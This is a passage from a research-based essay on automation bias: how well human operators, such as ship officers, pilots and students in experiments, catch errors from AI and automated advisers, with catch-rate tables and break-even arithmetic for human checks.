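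More than half of the officers would meet no hard encounter. About 97 per cent of those using A and about 74 per cent of those using B would receive no wrong recommendation. Most users of B, the poor adviser, would therefore have the same error-free experience as most users of A, the good one, and no basis for trusting it less. Some of the officers who did receive a wrong recommendation from B would not notice the error. Lee and See point out that because people monitor a trusted system less, trust can continue to grow even when faults occur occasionally.

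How much trust grows in practice is uncertain. Muir and Moray found that, with a few notable exceptions, trust changed very little with experience, so an officer might trust the machine about as much after an uneventful year as at the start. The premise that an advisory stage produces well-placed trust remains in doubt, because a year without hard encounters does not test whether the officer is right to trust the machine in them, whether that trust has risen or was high from the start.

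Trust also depends on the order of good and bad experiences. Lee and See report that when a system starts out unreliable, people trust it and rely on it less even after it improves, and that trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and then declines. A developer who releases a poor adviser early, planning to improve it with the data, may find that crews ignore the better version. Starting on easy routes avoids this but creates the opposite danger, that crews will carry their trust over to harder routes. This second danger seems worse for safety, because officers who distrust an adviser at least keep their own lookout.

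### Alarms that are usually false

Distrust can be a correct reading of the odds. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 is dangerous, and that a collision alarm sounds in 95 per cent of dangerous encounters (its hit rate) and in 5 per cent of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Over 10,000 encounters, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe encounters | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
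| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16 per cent. Safe encounters are so much more common than dangerous ones that false alarms in a small fraction of them make up most of the total. A perfect hit rate would raise the share of true alarms only to about 17 per cent. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

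An officer who works with this alarm hears about five false warnings for each true one, so will probably respond more slowly. This is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Lee and See cite experiments by Bliss and colleagues in which false alarms lengthened people's response times. The experimenters could counteract the delay by spreading gossip that the false-alarm rate was lower than it was. A good reputation can therefore make people respond quickly to an alarm even if the alarm has not improved.

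Whether it is sensible to ignore such an alarm depends on what else the officer knows. With no other information, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1 to 16 per cent. That easily justifies a look at the radar, but perhaps not an immediate hard turn, which has its own risks. If the officer has been watching the other ship and has good grounds to put the chance of danger at 1 in 1,000, the alarm raises it to only about 2 per cent, provided that the alarm's mistakes are unrelated to the officer's. It may then be reasonable to carry on without another check if two other ships need attention. But an officer who ignores every alarm out of habit will miss all 95 true warnings.

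After a collision, investigators will see the one true alarm that the officer dismissed but may miss the hundreds of false ones that came before it. An advisory system can therefore also lead investigators to blame a person who responded reasonably to its record.

The same alarm deserves far more trust when it is silent than when it sounds. When it is silent, the chance of danger is about 1 in 1,900. A single rating of trust in the alarm cannot cover both cases. An officer who is rightly sceptical of the warnings may also be right to relax when there are none, but would then risk missing the five dangerous encounters in the table that produce no alarm.

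### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire, which is suitable because trust is an attitude, but people's answers can be a poor guide to what they do at the controls. An operator who calls automation trustworthy in a survey may still check it. Lee and See discuss an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who first gave participants a questionnaire meant to measure their tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53 per cent of its failures and people with low scores only 19 per cent, although high scores were supposed to indicate complacency. Lee and See think it possible that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the system in front of them.

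Trust is also hard to separate from related ideas in a questionnaire. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each one, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. The researchers found no evidence that the ratings came to match the system's actual performance more closely over the 15 cases.

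That second finding is weak evidence against learning by experience, because the participants never saw the correct diagnoses and so had little to learn from. They were also laypeople with half an hour's exposure. An officer of the watch, by contrast, often finds out whether a predicted passing distance was right. Where operators get no such feedback, as when they refuse a recommendation, the study suggests that exposure alone won't correct their trust.

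The alternative is to observe behaviour, for example how often operators follow advice or how long they look at the radar before accepting a turn. Behaviour is closer to what matters for safety, but it measures reliance, which does not always follow from trust. An officer can also agree with the system without relying on it, if they had already decided on the turn before the system recommended it.

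In their position paper *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticise how researchers infer calibration from behaviour. They write that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, and that several studies, including two from 2025, have counted how often users agree with the AI and follow it. They draw partly on a 2025 review of 24 years of research on trust in AI, with Benk as first author.

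An acceptance rate of 95 per cent in an advisory trial shows that officers found the system acceptable, but not whether their trust was well placed. Suppose two officers each receive 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and each follows 95. One rejects exactly the five wrong recommendations, giving a catch rate of 100 per cent and no false overrides. The other follows all five and rejects five good ones, giving a catch rate of zero and five false overrides. To assess whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to count agreement separately for correct and incorrect advice, and preferably for easy and hard situations too.

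Separate counts require someone to know which advice was wrong, and Benk and Sokol object more broadly that this is often impossible. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, where the options and outcomes are known. In less defined ones, a person may need to reconsider the goal or the options, and a measure that records only whether they accepted the advice misses this. Collision avoidance falls between the two. Radar records of how close two ships passed can show that some recommendations were plainly wrong, but several turns may be safe, and experienced captains may disagree about which is best. An officer who doubts a recommended turn may also slow down to gain time before choosing. A trial that recorded only acceptance and rejection would count slowing down as a rejection, and as a false override if the recommended turn later proved safe.

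## How often do people catch wrong advice in experiments?

Researchers can measure the catch rate directly in a laboratory because they choose which advice is wrong. They typically give people a demanding task, a computer aid that is usually right and the information needed to check it, and then make the aid fail. Catch rates in these experiments range from almost zero to 95 per cent. The differences probably depend a good deal on how much else participants had to do, how long they had, and whether they had already seen the aid fail.

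### Students watching gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates each worked at a screen divided into four parts. In one, they followed a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. In another, they watched a map and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point. The third had four gauges whose pointers sometimes moved into a red zone, and students had ten seconds to respond before the pointer returned to normal. For half of the students, the fourth part displayed messages from the computer, which announced events and recommended responses.

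The aid failed in 12 of 100 events. In six, it displayed nothing although the map or a gauge showed that action was needed. In the other six, it gave advice that contradicted the map or gauges. The evidence of each error was on the same screen as the advice. The experimenters had also told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, so they caught 59 per cent. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18, so they caught 97 per cent. The aided students caught wrong recommendations less often than unannounced events. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations and so caught about 35 per cent. Individual students varied widely, with one following none of the wrong recommendations and 23 per cent following all six.

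The students followed this advice even though they underrated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, and they also underestimated how often its recommendations were right.

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid helped them with the 88 events that it got right. According to the abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events in which the aid failed. Carrying out the aid's recommendations automatically would have produced about 88 correct responses, so the students' supervision added almost nothing to the average score, even though they could see every one of the aid's errors.

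The aid raised the students' scores by about 13 percentage points on the events it got right and lowered them by about 52 points on the events it got wrong. At those rates, it would do more harm than good if it failed in more than about one event in five. This rough estimate counts every event equally, although the harm from one wrong turn at sea can outweigh the benefit of a hundred prompt reports. It also assumes that people would check an unreliable aid no more often than a good one.

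Ships and aircraft often have a second person on watch. Skitka tested whether this helps in another experiment with the same task, in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as pilot and co-pilot. The pairs caught no more errors than the students working alone. Across all conditions, participants caught 69 per cent of the unannounced events and 46 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, and none of the students had a professional crew's training in cross-checking. A parallel NASA simulation also found automation bias in two-pilot crews, but had no pilots working alone for comparison.

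### Pilots and a false fire message

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of airliners with computerised displays on simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes such trials on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check for a fire with five other indicators.

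Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they knew this was not the correct procedure. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The near-zero catch rate among professionals is the most worrying result in this literature, but it concerns only one kind of message, a fire warning. An uncontrolled fire can destroy an airliner, while the plane can still fly with an engine shut down, so a pilot in a hurry has some reason to act on the warning before checking it. The same pilots might have been more careful with a recommendation to change course. Aviation Today does not report the number of participants, so an exact rate cannot be calculated from "virtually all".

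The equipment seems to affect the decision. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists. An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, tested pilots on ice forming on the wing or the tail, which require different responses. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid and did worse with an inaccurate one, although they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was.

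### An aid that is right until it fails

The students in Skitka's experiments had little training and met a failure about once in every eight events. Manzey and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of an experienced operator with a good adviser. Their 56 engineering students spent four and a half hours learning to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and all of them passed a test on it. On the second day, 42 of them worked with one of three automated aids and 14 worked without one.

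The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave a wrong diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on tank levels, flow readings or history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults, but the most complicated ones also required the student to intervene in the system and watch the effect. The researchers had warned the students that their aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

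Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis and 24 (57 per cent) caught the error. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis.

The amount of help made no significant difference to how many students caught the wrong advice. The catch rate was 57 per cent with an aid that only diagnosed the fault, 50 per cent with one that also recommended what to do, and 64 per cent with one that carried out the repair after confirmation. This seems to conflict with the icing experiment, in which pilots did worse with more advice. But with 14 students in each group, Manzey and colleagues could have detected only a very large difference, so their result is weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter.

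In a second experiment, all 88 students used the aid that carried out repairs after confirmation, and all received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For 44 of them it was the first wrong diagnosis, and 35 (80 per cent) caught it. The other 44 had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and 42 of them (95 per cent) caught the one at the end.

Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final error made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the fear that a long run of good advice makes people careless. But the 20 diagnoses took only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work.

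The students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high even as their trust returned, at least for a few hours. They opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent among students who had not seen the aid fail.

Results vary widely even for the same type of task. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a simulated life-support system. In one, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 per cent did, which gives catch rates of 79 and 25 per cent. Quoting only one of these studies could make human oversight look either fairly good or very poor.

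### Reviews and medical AI

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that AI explanations can make users more willing to accept advice but often fail to improve decisions or reduce over-reliance. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Spending more effort on checking made people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

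These conclusions are about what makes over-reliance more or less likely, so they do not provide an average catch rate for a safety case. They may also make over-reliance look more common than it is, because of how Romeo and Conti selected studies. They searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and included only studies focused on these topics, which favours experiments designed to find such errors. They also excluded conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their work on AI advice.

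Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of older computer aids in 2012. According to Romeo and Conti, the review found that experience can reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Complex tasks, heavy workload and time pressure increase over-reliance. Crews face all three when several ships converge in a narrow channel, so they probably catch wrong advice less often in these encounters, where catching it matters most, than people do in experiments run in calm conditions.

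Medical studies have tested professionals who work with AI, but the accuracy figures can be hard to convert into catch rates. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or a little under 2 per cent of all readings, to automation bias.

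The catch rate behind that figure depends on how often the AI was wrong. If it was wrong on 4 per cent of the scans, the clinicians missed over 40 per cent of its errors, but if it was wrong on 10 per cent, they missed fewer than 20 per cent. The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that the AI helped these clinicians, but it does not show that they were good at catching its errors. A clinician can also usually look at a scan again, while an officer of the watch has to decide before the ships get too close.

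### What distinguished the people who caught errors

In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already seen the aid fail did best. But such experience is not enough by itself. Skitka's students encountered 12 failures each and knew that the aid was unreliable, yet they still followed most of its wrong recommendations. However, they had practised for only ten minutes, had to keep a joystick on target, and had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. Manzey's students knew their system well and could take longer over a diagnosis, although they also had smaller tasks to do at the same time. Seeing an aid fail may help mainly when people have the skill and time to check it.

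In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis also took longer over each reading when it contradicted the aid, while those who missed the error spent no longer on contradictory readings than on ordinary ones. The two groups had spent similar times on each reading while the aid was right, so timing the students before the aid failed would not have shown who would miss the error.

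In Skitka's experiment with pairs, some students were told that they must verify every recommendation, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong recommendations. Other students were taught how people over-rely on automated aids and how to avoid it. They caught 57 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 36 per cent after the standard instructions, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

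Feeling responsible seems to matter more than being told that one is responsible. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Imposing accountability on pilots in the 1998 study had no significant effect. BrainFacts reports a similar result from a hiring study, in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help. People who feel accountable may simply be more careful to begin with. A rule that names the ship's master as responsible is therefore unlikely to raise the catch rate by itself.

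### How far the numbers carry over to ships, aircraft and cars

Pilots and officers of the watch might check advice more carefully than students in a laboratory do, because lives are at stake. They also know their equipment far better than most participants do. Catch rates in service could therefore be higher than in experiments with students, although the false fire message is a reason not to count on professional experience.

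The failure rates in these experiments probably bias the results in the other direction. Skitka's aid failed in 12 per cent of events, and the aid in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues failed once in 19 diagnoses. A system fit for a ship's bridge should fail much less often, so an officer might work for months between errors, which an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot reproduce. If a recent failure makes people check more, as it did in the second Manzey experiment, laboratory catch rates may overstate how often officers would catch a better machine's errors.

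Planted errors are also unusually clear. In Skitka's experiments the gauges were always right, so any disagreement meant that the aid was wrong. Airliner cockpits are partly like this. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that pilots of modern airliners work mostly with precise and reliable instruments, and that their main task is to notice when one display does not fit the others. An officer on a ship's bridge, however, also has to judge lights in haze, weak radar echoes and what another captain intends to do. If the advice conflicts with a faint echo, the echo may be wrong. The AI may also be only slightly wrong, for example by advising a turn that is ten degrees too small, and the officer can miss such an error without ignoring any clear contradiction.

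Most of these experiments are also small. In the first Manzey experiment, 42 students each received a single wrong diagnosis, and 57 per cent caught it (95 per cent confidence interval about 42 to 71 per cent). With only one error per student, the experiment can't show whether the students who missed it would also miss the next one. Skitka's results suggest that some would, since nearly half of her aided students followed at least five of six wrong recommendations.

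These experiments provide less evidence about false overrides, in which people reject good advice. Skitka's aided students failed to respond correctly to about 5 of the 88 events in which the aid was right. Some of those failures may have been slips or late responses, so the students probably knowingly rejected good advice less than 6 per cent of the time.

### Which catch rates can be defended?

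The table includes only results that give a catch rate or something close to one. In each case, participants had access to evidence that exposed the error.

| Error and evidence against it | Participants with an aid | Caught | Correct without an aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fire message; five other indicators (Aviation Today) | Airline pilots, number not given | Almost none | Not tested |
| Wrong recommendation; gauges and map (Skitka's report) | 40 students | 35% | Not comparable |
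| The same, working alone or in pairs | 144 students | 46% | Not tested |
| Unannounced event; gauges and map | 40 students | 59% | 97% |
| The same, working alone or in pairs | 144 students | 69% | Not tested |
| Wrong diagnosis; system readings (Manzey and colleagues) | 42 trained students | 57% | 93% |
| The same, first failure | 44 trained students | 80% | Not tested |
| The same, after an earlier failure | 44 trained students | 95% | Not tested |

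A defensible working range for how often people catch wrong recommendations and diagnoses is 25 to 80 per cent. The lower figure comes from one of the earlier life-support studies, and the upper from trained students facing their first failure. For problems that the aid did not announce, the range is about 60 to 70 per cent, but it rests on a single simulated task. People can do much better, as the 95 per cent result shows, but few operators of a reliable system will by chance meet the conditions behind it. The pilots' response to the false fire message shows that people can do much worse when the advice concerns an emergency.

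A developer who assumes that operators will catch more than 80 per cent of errors should have measured the rate with the intended operators, under realistic workload and after a long period of good advice. The catch rate can determine whether an adviser is acceptable. If 1 per cent of an adviser's recommendations are wrong, operators who catch 80 per cent of the errors will let through 2 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and operators who catch 25 per cent will let through 7 or 8.

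## Why are machine errors missed, and when does a human check still help?

In laboratory studies, trained people accepted many wrong recommendations even with the evidence in front of them. Most explanations of this go back to *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants in which Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

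Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes two ironies of automation. Designers who see the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. On a ship, that probably means dealing with fog, a failed sensor, or three ships converging in a narrow channel. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes the related point that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. An officer who no longer handles easy crossings has less practice for hard ones.

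Strauch (2017), a retired US accident investigator, reused Bainbridge's title for his own review and concluded that the problems she raised were still unresolved after 35 years of research. But Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not an experiment, so each cause of missed errors needs separate evidence.

### Attention goes to other tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices. An officer who has a radio call to answer and a chart to correct will spend less time checking an automated system that seems to be working.

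The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who took up other tasks while the car controlled its speed or drove itself knew less about the traffic around them than when driving manually. It is less clear whether partial automation makes drivers look away more often. Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the earlier findings as mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*.

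People can also look at the evidence and fail to take it in. This apparently happened to most of the students who missed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had added an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbox, and 83 per cent of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when they were asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

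A recommendation may narrow attention in the same way. If the adviser proposes a turn to avoid a ship on the right, the officer will look at that ship but may not look for a fishing boat on the new course.

### Rare errors are hard to believe

People check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments with alarm systems whose output people could verify. The more often the alarms were right, the less people verified them (a slope of −0.52), and the same was true of silences, when the system raised no alarm (−0.90). If these slopes are unstandardized, people check silences about 9 percentage points less often when silences are right 10 points more often. People may adjust their checking more to silences than to alarms, but the difference between the two slopes was not quite statistically significant.

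Even an officer who does check has good reason to discount what they see. Suppose that a faint radar echo contradicts the adviser. Such an echo appears in 80 per cent of the encounters in which the adviser is wrong, but also in 5 per cent of those in which it is right, because of rain and waves. If the adviser is wrong once in 100 encounters, the chance that it is wrong given the echo is

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14 per cent.

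If the adviser is wrong only once in 1,000 encounters, the same echo raises the chance that it is wrong this time to less than 2 per cent. An officer who reasons perfectly would therefore slow down for the echo with the less reliable adviser but might ignore it with this one. The more reliable the adviser, the stronger the evidence an officer needs to overrule it, and the officer may not have that evidence.

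### Watching without acting

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) cites experimental evidence that operators who hand a task to a machine then have to monitor it, and that people are rather bad at monitoring for long periods.

A watch on a ship's bridge commonly lasts four hours, but Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Her claim, quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), draws on vigilance experiments from around 1950.

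The half-hour limit comes from people watching nearly empty displays, so it may not transfer exactly to a bridge with radio traffic and a view. It also applies more to supervised automation than to advice, because a recommended turn gives the officer something to judge, while a machine that turns the ship by itself does not. But when an advisory system fails to detect a boat, it gives no prompt either, and the officer depends on the same kind of watching.

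### A proper check can cost as much as the task

To verify a recommended turn, an officer may have to do the whole task of finding the other ships, working out their courses and choosing a turn independently. The adviser then saves work only when the officer skips part of the check. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer decides faster than a person can, and on more factors, the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

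If a careful check takes 30 seconds and one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the officer spends 50 minutes checking for every wrong recommendation. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the checking time rises to more than eight hours per error, and an officer who catches half of the errors spends over 16 hours for each one caught. Some of that time might be better spent keeping a lookout.

People do seem to make this trade. In Schuler's experiments, participants kept a moving target centred while searching images for threats with an imperfect aid. They accepted lower accuracy in the search to free attention for the target and so improve their overall score. Telling people in this position to be more careful would mean telling them to do the other task worse, which may partly explain why instructions to verify had so little effect on Skitka's students.

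### Little time and faded skills

An operator who has noticed an error still has to correct it, and Human Factors 101 points out that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time. Part of the delay is mental. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to work out what the process was doing and would do next.

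An officer on a ship may have much less time. Two ships that are two nautical miles apart and closing at 24 knots will meet in five minutes. If a machine starts a wrong turn at that point and the ship needs three minutes to get clear, the officer has two minutes to notice the error, find a better course and take the helm. If the machine only recommended the turn, the officer would have more time, because the ship would still be on its old course when the officer began to doubt the advice.

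Loss of skill is a slower problem. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that operators' knowledge develops best through use and feedback. She based these claims on general psychology, not on measurements of people working with automation, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. She also noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had first learned to run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. A trial of an AI adviser similarly relies on officers who learned to avoid collisions without one, so the share of the adviser's errors they catch may be too optimistic an estimate for officers who have always had one.

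### Does more automation make failures worse?

Several of these causes get stronger as the machine improves. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, calls this the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when needed. Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next.

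Even if people catch a smaller share of a better new machine's errors, the machine can still be at least as safe overall because it makes fewer errors. It is a mistake to combine the new machine's error rate with the share of errors people caught on the old one.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, from +1 (more automation always goes with better results) to −1 (always with worse). While the automation worked, more of it went with better performance (+0.51). When it failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been given more automation tended to do worse (−0.34).

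Six of the experiments compared aids that only helped people understand the situation with aids that also chose an action. In these, the correlations were much stronger, at +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing the action themselves keeps people aware of the situation.

This border complicates the case for a staged introduction because it separates two forms of advice. A display of how close two ships will pass is on the safer side, while a recommended turn is on the other side, together with a machine that steers. The meta-analysis therefore favours information over recommendations, but gives much weaker grounds for preferring a recommended turn to an automatic one. An officer who must accept or refuse a turn is still somewhat involved in choosing it, though, and the researchers advise keeping operators involved to some extent in both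 choosing and acting.

The evidence for the border is weak. The figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis, and one of them is the life-support experiment with 56 students. It also measures how well people worked by hand after the aid broke down, not whether they noticed errors from a working aid. The meta-analysis counted those missed errors under situation awareness, where the correlation was only −0.29 and two of 11 studies pointed the other way. Most participants were students, and the method recorded whether each difference was significant but not how large it was.

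Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not only in degree. If they are right, a shipowner can take the border as a warning about recommendations but not as an estimate of how much worse a crew will do.

### The arithmetic of a human check

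Operators also reject good advice, and this can cancel the benefit of the errors they catch. If every false override ends in an unsafe action, the joint error rate for a machine error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-override rate f is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The machine alone would have an error rate of e. The difference between the two is ec − (1 − e)f, so the human check helps only if

ec > (1 − e)f.

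Suppose a machine errs at rate e, and its operator catches a fraction c of those errors but overrides a fraction f of its correct choices. The human check reduces total errors when ce > f(1 − e), where the left side is the errors the operator removes and the right side is the errors the operator adds. When e is small, this means roughly that c must be greater than f/e. If f is half of e, operators must catch about half of the machine's errors to break even.

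The table shows this calculation for two machines, per 10,000 choices, using invented rates. In illustration A, e is 0.01, c is 0.5 and f is 0.002. In illustration B, the machine makes a tenth as many errors (e is 0.001), its operator catches a smaller share of them (c is 0.3), and f is still 0.002.

| | A: ordinary machine | B: very good machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone | 100 | 10 |
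| Errors that the operator misses | 50 | 7 |
| Errors that the operator adds | 20 | 20 |
| Errors by both together | 70 | 27 |
| Joint error rate | about 0.007 | about 0.0027 |

The human check prevents 30 errors in A and adds 17 in B. Even with better monitoring, the check would increase errors in B, because an operator who caught all ten of the machine's errors would still add 20 new ones.

Suppose an unaided officer would get 2 per cent of these choices wrong, or 200 in 10,000. Both partnerships would then make far fewer errors than the officer alone, and B would make fewer than A, although B's machine would make fewer still without the officer. If the unaided officer got only 0.5 per cent wrong, A would be worse than having no adviser. Someone deciding whether to install an adviser should compare the partnership with the unaided officer. The comparison with the machine alone matters when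 deciding whether to remove the officer's check. Both comparisons need a good estimate of e, which is hard to get when errors are rare.

The result for B also depends on what happens after an override. An officer who rejects a correct turn and slows down instead may lose a few minutes and endanger nobody. If only one false override in ten ends in an unsafe action, the officer in B adds 2 errors instead of 20, the total falls to 9, and the check helps slightly. The check breaks even when about 15 per cent of false overrides end in an unsafe action.

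Laboratory results suggest that false overrides are a real problem. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people decided whether a signal was present with the help of an aid that also reported its level of certainty. The aid's sensitivity was d′ = 3, which means it would be right about 93 per cent of the time if it favoured neither answer. Participants' results with the aid were close to those of the least efficient strategies modelled in the study, and pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a person helped by a more reliable aid usually does better than they would alone but worse than if they had simply followed the aid.

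### When an aid is worse than none

An unreliable enough aid makes people do worse than they would without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon compared experiments on imperfect aids and estimated that this happens when the aid is right less than about 70 per cent of the time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 per cent. Operators would be no worse off if they could ignore a bad aid completely, but they may go on depending on it after its reliability has fallen below the threshold.

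The estimate is rough. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis more strictly for the US aviation regulator in *Separation Management*. Using 12 studies, they put the threshold at 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent. Wickens and Dixon had included only experiments in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes, so their figure may not hold for an adviser that does not show the raw data.

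An aid's reliability is also surprisingly hard to measure. Rein and colleagues examined whether the regulator's conflict probe, software that warns controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close, was above the threshold. It was if they counted every pair of aircraft that the software correctly left alone as a success, but it fell below even the lower end of the confidence interval if they left these pairs out.

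A collision alarm can be right in 95 per cent of encounters even though only 16 per cent of its warnings are true, because the total includes encounters in which it correctly stayed silent. Rein and colleagues suggest counting a correct silence only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information. A developer who claims an adviser is 95 per cent reliable should therefore say which encounters are in the total.

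### Human and machine can fail on the same cases

A machine and an officer can make mistakes for the same reason. Fog hides a small boat from both cameras and eyes, and clutter on a radar screen can confuse both software and officer. Suppose a machine gets 1 encounter in 100 wrong and an unaided officer gets 1 in 50 wrong. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure in 1 encounter in 5,000, but that figure is correct only if their failures are unrelated.

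Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 encounters happen in fog, and that the machine makes 90 errors in these and 10 in the other 9,000. The officer catches 90 per cent of the errors in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog, which is 9 of the 10 and 36 of the 90, or 45 per cent overall. If a researcher tested the same officer with 100 planted errors spread evenly over all encounters, only 10 would fall in fog, and the officer would catch 85 of the 100. The researcher would estimate that the officer misses 15 per cent of the machine's errors, when the real figure is 55 per cent.

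A human and a machine can also miss the same thing in good weather. Shin gave four AI models written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models almost always mentioned the second finding when told to report everything significant. When they were told to work up the nodule in detail, GPT-4o, now an old model, mentioned it in 8 per cent of cases, and the best of the four in 53 per cent. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios. Because the cases were written and other language models judged the answers, the percentages are little guide to how a ship's adviser would perform.

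The mechanism is still plausible. A system built to assess ships may not flag a drifting container, and an officer who looks only at what the system flags will miss it too. Shin describes this as two attention gates in series. The officer's check helps most when it uses information the machine lacks, such as a radio call in which the other ship's captain explains what he is about to do.

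## What happened when drivers supervised automated cars?

Road vehicles are probably the hardest test of the claim that people catch a machine's errors. Ship's officers and airline pilots are trained for their jobs, while drivers can use automated steering the day they buy a car, without training or reading the manual. Drivers also have seconds to react, while a ship's officer may have minutes. A car travelling at 70 km/h reaches an obstacle 60 metres ahead in about three seconds. Carmakers also sell supervised automation as a product in its own right.

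### Warnings and emergency braking, compared with partial automation

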